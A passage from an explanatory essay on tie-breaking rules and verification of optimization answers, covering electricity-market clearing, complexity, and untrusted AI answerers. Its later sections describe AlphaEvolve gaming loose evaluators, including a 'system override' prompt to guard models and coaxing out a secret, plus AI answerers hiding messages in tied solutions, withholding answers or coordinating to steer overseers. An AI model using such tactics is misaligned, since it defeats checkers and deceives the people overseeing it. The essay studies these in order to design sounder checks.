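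This ranking settles ties, but it can also lead to a plan with fewer transplants. Suppose Ann's pair can either swap with Bob's or join a three-way exchange with Carol's and Dan's that has no embedded swap. The three-way exchange produces one more transplant, but the swap ranks higher on the first objective because it is less likely to fall through. A program that put the number of transplants first would choose the three-way exchange.

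Each later objective applies only to the plans that are optimal for all the earlier ones. A checker therefore needs proof that no plan has more two-way exchanges, then proof that no plan with the same number of two-way exchanges has more transplants, and so on. Five objectives can require five optimality proofs. Without the second proof, the checker can't rule out that the answerer gave up a transplant to get a plan it preferred.

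Even after five stages, two plans can have the same score. A score with many components makes this less likely, but only a final rule such as dictionary order can guarantee that no tie remains.

### Rules in the European electricity market

EUPHEMIA, the algorithm that clears Europe's day-ahead electricity market, combines nearly all these rules. According to N-SIDE, the market covers 27 countries and produced an average economic benefit of €11.8 billion a day in 2024. The algorithm accepts or rejects orders to maximize economic surplus, the combined gain of buyers, sellers and network operators. PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024), written by the power exchanges that developed it, sets out how it handles ties. (The NEMO Committee's *Publications* page lists an updated description from December 2025, so some details may have changed.)

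Some sellers submit block orders, which the market may have to accept or reject as a whole. If two block orders are identical and only one fits, the one with the earlier timestamp wins. When the timestamps also matched, EUPHEMIA used to prefer the order with the lower identification number. This became unfair once several exchanges could operate in one area, because each exchange numbers its own orders, and one that had reached higher numbers would have lost every tie. EUPHEMIA now breaks these ties using a hash, a code computed from the details of each order. The PCR PXs call this "repeatable randomness" because the result looks random but is the same every time.

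Both parts of the rule can favour someone. A timestamp favours traders with fast connections. *Equal Opportunity*, a paper on ordering transactions in blockchains, describes how faster networks let participants systematically bias the ordering without breaking its rules. It proposes that equally qualified candidates should have equal chances. A hash doesn't favour speed, but if traders could calculate it in advance, they could vary an unimportant detail of an order until they got a favourable hash. Ethereum's draft rule prevents this by adding a random number that nobody knows beforehand.

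Prices can tie as well. In the earlier fifteen-generator example, any price between $10 and $25 was valid at a demand of exactly 225 MWh. EUPHEMIA would choose the midpoint, $17.50. When several areas share a price, it chooses the one that minimizes the sum of the squared distances from each area's own midpoint. This has a single solution because the objective is strictly convex. *Price indeterminacy in day-ahead market* (2015) gives an example of two areas connected by a line of unlimited capacity. Taken separately, their valid ranges are €10 to €60 and €30 to €50, with midpoints of €35 and €40. The common price must lie between €30 and €50, and the rule sets it at €37.50. If the two areas were merged into one, the rule would set it at €40, which would move €50 from the buyers to the sellers of the 20 MWh traded.

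According to the 2015 document, the midpoint does not exist if an area's price has no upper or no lower limit, so the solver picks a price "randomly". In one example the result could be either €50 or €55. By 2024 the exchanges had a separate rule that let certain areas with only one kind of order take their neighbour's price.

After setting prices, EUPHEMIA solves five further optimizations to settle quantities and flows:

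1. Minimize the rejected volume of orders that accept any price.
2. Share any remaining shortage equally among the areas that take part in sharing.
3. Maximize the traded volume.
4. Apply priority numbers to orders that have them.
5. Choose the flows on the lines by assigning each line a linear and a quadratic cost.

Equal sharing works here because electricity is divisible. If buyers who would pay any price want 100 MWh in one area and 300 MWh in another, and only 200 MWh is available, each area gets half of what its buyers want, as long as the lines can carry the power.

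These rules settle many ties but not all. The rule for block orders covers only orders that are identical in price, quantity and several other respects. It does not cover a choice between one order for 100 MWh and two for 50 MWh at the same price, though both options can produce the same surplus. If they tie, EUPHEMIA keeps the solution it found first, as branch-and-bound solvers normally do.

The search may also stop before reaching the optimum. According to the 2024 description, it has a time limit of 12 minutes and will not find the optimal solution in every case. The total time allowed for the calculation rose from 17 to 30 minutes in October 2025, according to the NEMO Committee's *MCCG supporting document*. A shortfall of 0.01% of the average daily benefit would be €1.2 million, which could easily exceed the difference in benefit between two quite different sets of accepted orders.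 The five later optimizations make the outcome precise only for the selection of orders that the search reached.

The exchanges try to make that selection reproducible. EUPHEMIA measures time in units of computation and makes parallel processor threads wait for each other at fixed points, so that their timing does not change the result. Even so, a faster computer can examine more solutions before the time limit. An auditor who repeats the calculation can confirm that the software ran as described, but not that the result is optimal.

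### How hard it is to find the prescribed answer

Tie-breaking adds little work to a linear program, because each further stage is another linear program with its own short certificate. But a tie-breaking rule can make a trivial problem hard when the decisions are yes-or-no.

For any logical formula F and new variable y, it is easy to find values that make "y or F" true, because setting y to true is enough. The problem becomes hard if a tie-breaking rule requires the first solution in dictionary order, with y listed first and "false" before "true". That solution sets y to false if some assignment makes F true, and to true otherwise, so finding it determines whether F can be true, which is the standard example of a hard problem in NP. Checking a proposed solution is just as difficult, for the same reason as with the knapsack problem. A short proof that a solution with y true comes first would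 also prove that F can never be true.

Mark Krentel proved in 1988 that finding the first satisfying assignment in dictionary order is exactly as hard as the hardest problems a fast procedure could solve if it could ask a series of NP questions, using each answer to choose the next. Finding the length of the shortest travelling salesman tour is equally hard. Breaking ties by dictionary order therefore does not move the travelling salesman problem into a harder class, although it may require many more optimizations. Other rules can be harder to apply. Seinosuke Toda proved that finding the middle satisfying assignment in dictionary order, instead of the first, is as hard as counting all of them.

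Finding the first assignment is easier for some restricted types of formula. *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae* (Reith and Vollmer, 1998) studies a family of restricted types and shows that, for each one, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or as hard as Krentel's optimization problems.

A checker could skip the tie-breaking rule if the optimum were known to be unique, but determining that is also hard. For the travelling salesman problem, a procedure that can get answers to NP questions can find the length of the shortest tour by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, construct one such tour leg by leg, and then check whether a different tour has the same length. This puts the uniqueness question in Δ₂P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with answers to NP questions. Papadimitriou (1982), in *On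 the complexity of unique solutions*, proved that it is among the hardest problems in this class. *Uniqueness in quadratic and hyperbolic 0-1 programming problems* (2013) proves the same for problems with yes-or-no decisions where the objective contains products of pairs of decisions or is a ratio of two weighted sums.

Fairness can add to the difficulty, as in the ranked pairs voting method. This method compares every pair of candidates, sorts the victories by margin, and accepts them one by one, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose Ann beats Bob, Bob beats Carol and Carol beats Ann, all by the same margin. Taking the victories in that order means accepting the first two and skipping the third, so Ann wins. A different order can make Bob or Carol the winner.

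The ranked pairs voting method is fast when it breaks ties between equal margins in a fixed order, but it then favours some candidates because of their place in a list. A neutral version treats all candidates alike by declaring everyone who wins under at least one tie-breaking order a winner. Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved in 2012 that deciding whether a given candidate is one of these winners is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in NP. An order that makes the candidate win is a short proof that the candidate is a winner, but no comparable proof is known for showing that a candidate is not.

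### Why a tie-break needs an exact optimum

All these rules assume that the answerer can find the tied plans, which means solving the original problem exactly. A checker that allows a tolerance might try to apply a rule to the whole acceptable set instead, by requiring the acceptable plan with the smallest value of some secondary quantity g:

minimize g(x) subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · z*

The cost limit depends on the optimum z*. The checker can remove this dependence by publishing a fixed budget, but the answerer still has to minimize g exactly. If the checker also allows a tolerance δ for g, it accepts every plan within the budget whose g is at most (1 + δ) times the minimum. Quantities that neither f nor g measures can still vary among these plans. A third objective with its own tolerance has the same problem. The answerer's choice disappears only if some stage has a tolerance of zero and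 a unique optimum.

A tie-breaking rule can exclude almost nothing if it has its own tolerance. In the earlier example, a company places 1,000 orders at $10 each, and a 1% cost tolerance lets the answerer use an $11 alternative for up to 100 of them. Suppose each order from a first-choice supplier causes 10 kg of emissions, each alternative causes 9 kg, and the rule requires the lowest emissions within the cost tolerance. The minimum is 9,900 kg, reached by using 100 alternatives. About 6 × 10¹³⁹ plans do this, so the company needs a further rule to choose among them. If the checker also allows emissions to be 1% above their minimum, the limit rises to 9,999 kg, which any plan with at least one alternative meets. The emissions rule then excludes only one of the roughly 10¹⁴⁰ plans within the cost limit, the plan with no alternatives.

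In continuous problems, the sum of squares works much better as a second objective. Let x* be the acceptable plan with the smallest sum of squares. For a convex problem, every other acceptable plan x satisfies

‖x − x*‖² ≤ ‖x‖² − ‖x*‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of squares and the left side is the squared distance between the plans. A plan that nearly minimizes the sum of squares must therefore lie close to x*, and no secondary quantity can vary much unless it is very sensitive to small changes in the plan. On the first triangle at a cost tolerance of 1%, x* is (99, 2). If the sum of squares may exceed its minimum by 1%, x₂ can be at most about 10, compared with 100 without the rule. At 0.0001% it can differ from 2 by no more than 0.1.

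This version is also less sensitive to errors in the data. A very slight tilt of the triangle's edge makes either (100, 1) or (100, 100) the unique optimum, depending on the direction. At a tolerance of 1%, the least-norm rule returns (99, 2) for the original triangle and both tilted ones. In exchange, it gives up 1% of the objective and favors small numbers, which the customer may not want.

This remedy doesn't work for whole-number decisions, because the proof of the inequality uses averages of plans. For these decisions, near-ties can be harder to settle than exact ties. In an assignment problem, an optimal schedule can use only cells whose cost equals the sum of the two prices. The answerer can therefore delete all the other cells and solve an ordinary assignment problem, which is easy, with the secondary quantity as the cost. With a tolerance, the schedule may also use the other cells.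 Suppose many separate pairs of workers can swap jobs, and each swap raises the cost by one amount and improves the secondary quantity by another. Choosing the best set of swaps within the allowed cost is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

Rounding costs before comparing them moves the point where the answer switches but does not remove it. Suppose a rule rounds all costs down to a multiple of $10 million and treats plans with the same rounded cost as tied. A factory costs $105 million in the first town and c million in the second, and the first town wins ties. As c rises, the answer switches from the second town to the first at 105 with exact costs and at 100 with rounded costs. An answerer that can prove only that c is between 99.9 and 100.1 cannot tell which town the rounding rule picks.

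No other rule of this kind avoids the problem. Under any sensible tolerance, only the second town is acceptable when c is 50, and only the first when c is 200, so the rule must switch towns at some value in between. When c is close to that value, the answerer has to know c with an error smaller than the distance between the two, however generous the tolerance is elsewhere.

Randomly shifting the rounding boundaries can make such cases rare. If the boundaries lie 10 million apart and a published random number sets their starting point, a boundary falls inside a gap of 0.2 million only 2% of the time. In those cases the checker must require a tighter proof, because otherwise the answerer could choose between the two roundings. Even when the rounding is clear, finding the prescribed plan among those with the same rounded cost requires an exact solution.

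### Who writes the rule

Whoever writes a tie-breaking rule also makes a choice. On the three-worker problem, a list that begins with "worker 3 does job A", "worker 2 does job B" and "worker 1 does job C" selects the reverse schedule. The rule-writer can select any of the six schedules by reordering the list, and the answerer will then produce a valid proof that it followed the rule. This also works for larger assignment problems, since the rule-writer can always put the cells of a preferred schedule at the top of the list.

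Whoever writes the rule has less power if it is in place before the costs are known, because it is not yet clear which schedules will tie. But a fixed list can still give someone a lasting advantage. If the three jobs recur every day at the same costs, worker 1 gets job A every time. New random numbers each day would spread the jobs evenly over the long run, but everyone involved would have to trust the daily draw.

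## What an untrusted answerer can do with the remaining choice

If the tolerance and any tie-breaking rule still allow more than one answer, an answerer that can solve the problem can usually also find the allowed answer that suits it best. This takes one more optimization, which is seldom much harder than the original.

Let h(x) be the answerer's private cost for plan x, such as the number of orders that go to its competitors. Instead of minimizing the official cost f, the answerer minimizes

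f(x) + w · h(x)

for some small positive weight w. Call the resulting plan y, and let x* be a true optimum, with cost z*. Since y has the lowest combined cost,

f(y) − z* ≤ w · (h(x*) − h(y))

If h varies by at most R across the feasible plans, the objective value of y exceeds the optimum z* by at most wR. Setting w = εz*/R therefore guarantees that y passes at tolerance ε. The constraints stay the same, so if h is a weighted sum of the unknowns, linear programs and assignment problems each remain the same type of problem.

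In the earlier example with 20 workers and 20 jobs, all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments tie. An answerer that wants worker 1 to do job A can lower the cost of that pairing by one cent in its own copy of the table and run its usual software. The resulting assignment is still optimal at the true costs, and a checker can verify this with the original 40 prices.

When decisions must be whole numbers, the answerer's private search for the plan that suits it best can be easier than the official search for the lowest cost. Proving that the official cost is close to optimal may take most of the computing time, and the answerer doesn't have to prove that a plan is the best one for itself.

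An answerer that can barely find one acceptable plan gains nothing from the remaining choice, because it has no other plans to compare. It also has to predict which plan serves it better. If its predictions are right 60% of the time when two plans are tied, it gets the plan that serves it better 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The number of acceptable plans is a poor guide to the harm an untrusted answerer can do by choosing among them. Identical lorries can be assigned to routes in many ways without affecting anyone, while a choice between two factory sites can decide which town gets the jobs. The stakes also depend on the surrounding rules. For example, if electricity prices barely depend on the schedule, controlling the schedule would bring little income.

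### Signatures hidden in valid solutions

Research on chip design shows how much private information a good solution can carry. Companies that sell designs want to mark them so they can prove who made a copy. A circuit has to work correctly, so it can't be marked with tiny errors the way a photograph can. *Hiding Signatures in Graph Coloring Solutions*, a 1999 paper on such marks, therefore proposes adding constraints to the problem before solving it.

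Qu and Potkonjak (1998), in *Analysis of watermarking techniques for graph coloring problem*, studied this for graph colouring, the task of using as few colours as possible to colour the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. Compilers solve this problem to decide which of a program's variables can share a storage slot in the processor.

The signature is a string of zeros and ones. The designer numbers the points and goes through them in order, using one bit of the signature per point. At each point, the designer finds the next two points in the numbering that have no link to it, and adds a link to the first if the bit is 0 or to the second if it is 1. Any valid colouring of the enlarged network is also valid for the original, and it gives different colours to the two points in every added link.

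On random networks of 1,000 points with half of all pairs linked, the average number of colours rose from 85.8 to 86 with a 1,000-bit signature and to 86.8 with a 2,000-bit one. On networks from real programs, the number usually didn't increase. One network of 621 points carried a 621-bit signature and still needed only 31 colours, the known minimum.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely such a signature is to appear by coincidence. If a colouring of 1,000 points uses 86 colours equally often, about 5,300 pairs share a colour, out of roughly 250,000 unlinked pairs. An unmarked colouring therefore gives a particular unlinked pair different colours about 97.87% of the time. Treating the pairs as independent, the chance that it does so for all 1,000 signature pairs is

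0.9787¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one in two billion. Qu and Potkonjak prove that, for large random networks, a signature can make the chance of coincidence as small as the designer likes at a cost of at most one extra colour.

A related technique, fingerprinting, gives each customer a different solution so that the seller can trace illegal copies. In *Fingerprinting Intellectual Property Using Constraint-Addition*, Qu and Potkonjak (2000) generated millions of solutions, all optimal, for every network they tested from a real program. On random networks, producing many solutions without losing quality was relatively difficult.

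These designers had a legitimate purpose and published their method, but an answerer with a different purpose could add constraints in the same way. A checker that only counts colours and tests links would accept the result. An answerer could also encode a 61-bit message, or about seven letters, in its choice among the tied assignments of 20 workers.

### How AI search has exploited loose checks

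AI systems already propose solutions to automatic checkers. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores their output, and the model keeps revising the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been running in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

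*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, but it sometimes scored well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

One of the problems was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. *Math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025) explains that the first evaluator treated two distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so their distances passed as equal.

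The researchers fixed this by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Moving a cluster of corners ten times closer together typically makes the differences in distance about ten times smaller, but the divisor becomes a hundred times smaller, so the score gets worse. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

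In another problem, the evaluator estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always produced highly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to step functions with fixed step sizes. To find the largest sofa that can slide around a corner, they designed a conservative evaluator that counts only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the move. Otherwise, a sofa could cut through a wall between two recorded positions.

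Some evaluators contained language models. In a logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve had to question three guards, played by cheap models, to find the door with the largest prize, $110. It soon found a strategy that was logically perfect but earned only $83 on average, because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions. After further revisions, AlphaEvolve's program told the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully, and it earned the full $110 every time. In a separate guessing game, it learned to phrase questions so that a model revealed the secret it was supposed to keep. The researchers fixed this by allowing only yes-or-no answers.

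Other teams have had similar problems. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a measure of progress in a step-by-step procedure for simplifying geometric shapes. Some early candidates used information that only reflected how many steps had been taken. The researchers stopped this by giving the candidates no memory of earlier steps.

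Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) follows the same principle. AlphaEvolve improved a program that uses ordinary rounded numbers to search for a better bound on the speed of matrix multiplication. A separate program then recalculated the bound in exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the direction that could not make the bound look better than it was.

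Sometimes a loose tolerance makes little difference. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a paper on a similar system, reports a packing of 26 circles in a unit square, where the goal is to maximize the sum of the radii. The evaluator allowed errors of up to a millionth. The sum was 2.635983099, and it fell to 2.635982839 after the researchers adjusted the packing to satisfy the constraints exactly. AlphaEvolve's earlier record, which *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives as 2.63586276, came from a check that tolerated no overlap. The adjusted packing still beat that record by about 460 times the amount lost in the adjustment, so the improvement did not depend on the tolerance.

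Exploiting a loose check is different from pursuing a hidden aim within a sound one. The clustered polygon was a wrong answer, produced in pursuit of the score the researchers had set, and a better evaluator rejected it. An answerer with a hidden aim would return an answer that served the aim and that exact arithmetic would confirm as correct. None of these AI studies documents that behaviour. The human chip designers did deliberately make hidden choices among valid solutions, to protect their own work.

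A hidden aim would also be hard to recognize from the answers alone. Suppose an answerer faces 20 ties between two suppliers and chooses the same supplier every time. Fair coin tosses would pick that supplier all 20 times only about once in a million trials, but an indifferent solver might pick it every time because of the order of the input. An auditor could swap the suppliers' positions or replace their names with random codes. If the preference follows the name, the answerer is using information that should not affect the result. A capable answerer might still recognize a supplier from its prices when the names are hidden.

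### Extracting an answer the answerer did not pick

In 2010, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to get a useful answer from a hostile AI system without letting it choose which one. His post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes people questioning a series of hostile genies through an automatic filter, which reveals only whether a genie has produced an acceptable answer with a given property. People first ask for an answer one bit long, then two bits, and so on until a genie succeeds. They then determine the bits one by one. The result should be the shortest acceptable answer and, among those of equal length, the first in dictionary order.

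Suppose the acceptable answers are 010, 011 and 110. People put each question to a new genie, which they release if it succeeds and destroy if it fails. The first genie asked about a bit shows the filter an answer that begins with 0, so the first bit is 0. The next genie cannot find an answer that begins with 00, so the second bit is 1. Another genie produces 010, so the third bit is 0.

The filter checks each genie's answer, so a genie cannot fake success, but it can pretend to fail. If the first genie in this example withholds its answer, people conclude that the first bit is 1 and end up with 110. Christiano argued that no genie would do this, because each would care more about its own release than about anything that happened afterwards.

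Several commenters objected that the genies could predict each other's reasoning and coordinate without communicating. One suggested that the genies might commit to cooperating before any of them knew which ones would be worse off for it. Christiano later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all", and confirmed this in a comment.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a later post, uses interactive proofs to remove the false "no". The checker asks a series of questions that depend on random numbers the answerer cannot see, and a false claim has only a tiny chance of passing. Such a proof can show that no acceptable answer begins with 0, which an ordinary short proof may be unable to do. To steer people to 110, the answerer would now have to prove a false statement. If it stays silent, the process stops without an answer.

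The answerer can still refuse some questions, which might lead people to ask others and so influence their plans. It could also send a signal through how long it takes to reply, unless the reply time is fixed. The post describes strategic refusal as a potentially fatal obstacle, and does not settle how much extra work the answerer would have to do for the proofs.

### Adding a random constraint

Neither method is practical if the answerer cannot find or prove the first answer in dictionary order. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a check that does not require this. The checker draws a random constraint and accepts any good enough answer that satisfies it.

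Suppose some of the acceptable answers are dangerous. The checker draws a random hash function, which assigns each possible answer a number from 1 to m, and accepts an answer only if its number is 1. If the answers consist of yes-or-no decisions, the checker can instead draw random groups of decisions and toss a coin for each group to decide whether its number of "yes" decisions must be even or odd. Each rule excludes about half of the answers, so 27 rules leave about one in 134 million.

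Each dangerous answer survives with probability 1/m, so

chance that any dangerous answer survives ≤ |D| / m

where |D| is the number of dangerous answers. The expected number of surviving acceptable answers is |S|/m. For a suitable hash function, the variance of this number is no larger than its mean, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives

chance that no acceptable answer survives ≤ m / |S|

The sum of these two limits is smallest when m is the square root of |D| · |S|, where it equals

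2 · √(|D| / |S|)

If 10¹² answers are acceptable and 10⁴ of them are dangerous, the best m is 10⁸, and each kind of failure has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

The checker's extra work is negligible, but the answerer's may not be. If the answerer has no better method than generating acceptable plans and testing them, it needs about 10⁸ attempts, which take about 28 hours at a millisecond each.

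Choosing m is also difficult because people usually don't know the size of S or D. If the answerer returns nothing, they may assume that the constraint was too strict and reduce m. An answerer might withhold answers to get m reduced, much as a company can withhold a tighter bound to get a looser tolerance. In the example, lowering m to 1,000 would leave the answerer about ten dangerous answers to choose from. Fischer suggests comparing several AI systems to detect withheld answers, but notes that this fails if all sufficiently capable systems adopt the same strategy.

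### Are the unwanted answers rare?

The method assumes that D is a tiny share of S. Fischer argues that an answer is dangerous only if someone has optimized it for a harmful goal, and that highly optimized answers are rare. The examples from earlier sections show when the assumption holds. The last column gives the lowest guaranteed limit on the chance of failure, 2√(|D|/|S|). The limit for the ten continuous quantities assumes that the answerer reports them on a very fine grid.

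| Acceptable answers | Unwanted outcome | Share of answers | Limit on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 workers, all assignments tied | One particular assignment | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 workers, all assignments tied | Worker 1 gets job A | 1/20 | 45% |
| Three workers, six tied assignments | Worker 1 gets job A | 1/3 | None |
| Ten quantities, 10% tolerance | First quantity above 1.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.002% |
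| Ten quantities, 10% tolerance | First quantity above 1.5 | 1/1,024 | 6% |
| 1,000 orders, 1% tolerance | Rival firm gets 100 orders | 89% | None |

When assignments tie, the random constraint is good at blocking a particular hidden message, because only one assignment encodes it. It is much weaker against favouritism, because worker 1 gets job A in one of every 20 assignments, however many there are. Setting m close to |S| would reduce worker 1's chance of getting job A to roughly one in 20, but often no assignment would survive and the checker would have to draw again. The answerer could then keep claiming that nothing had survived until a draw allowed an assignment it wanted.

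With a tolerance, the unwanted outcome can even be the most common one. In the example with 1,000 orders, the answerer may give the rival firm up to 100 of them, and there are about nine times as many ways to choose 100 orders as 99. Most acceptable plans therefore give the rival all 100 orders that the tolerance allows. Any constraint strict enough to exclude all of these plans would probably exclude every other plan too. If the buyer knows that the rival's share matters, limiting that share is much simpler.

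The random constraint is most useful against rare choices that nobody has thought to forbid. Fischer gives the example of a software back door that relies on an obscure compiler bug. Very few correct programs would contain that back door by accident.

### When ordinary answers are unsafe

The writer Gwern objected in the comments that many ordinary answers are dangerous because of what they leave out. In Gwern's example, people ask a powerful AI system for a plan to cure cancer. The plan uses cloud computers and a database, but nobody remembers to set a unique password. Outsiders download the data, which includes a copy of the AI system. No step looks suspicious, and asking for the plan dozens of times doesn't help because most versions have the same omission.

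Fischer replied that removing deliberate selection by a superhuman adversary would still be extremely useful, because people would then have to defend only against accidents and other humans, for example by keeping the AI system off the internet. Fischer also restricts the method to goals for which most acceptable answers are safe. Another commenter doubted that the most ambitious goals meet this condition, since technology powerful enough to achieve them might also let its owner take over the world.

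Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet despite such warnings, and that even one binary choice could be enough. For example, if two databases are equally suitable but one is less secure by default, an answerer that can choose between them can greatly increase the chance of a leak. Another commenter pointed out that the random constraint leaves the answerer less control than this. If two plans satisfy the constraint, the answerer can choose between them, but it cannot change only the database within a plan.

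The difference is easy to calculate. If a share p of acceptable plans contains a weakness and k independently drawn plans survive, the answerer can choose a plan with the weakness with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If half of all plans use the less secure database, the chance that at least one surviving plan uses it is 50% with one survivor, 75% with two and 99.9% with ten. For a back door that occurs in one plan in a million, the chance is only 0.001% even with ten survivors. The commenter is therefore right that two surviving plans give the answerer less than full control of the database, but Gwern's concern about common weaknesses remains. Even a single plan drawn at random uses the less secure database half the time, so the buyer has to make a secure database one of the constraints.
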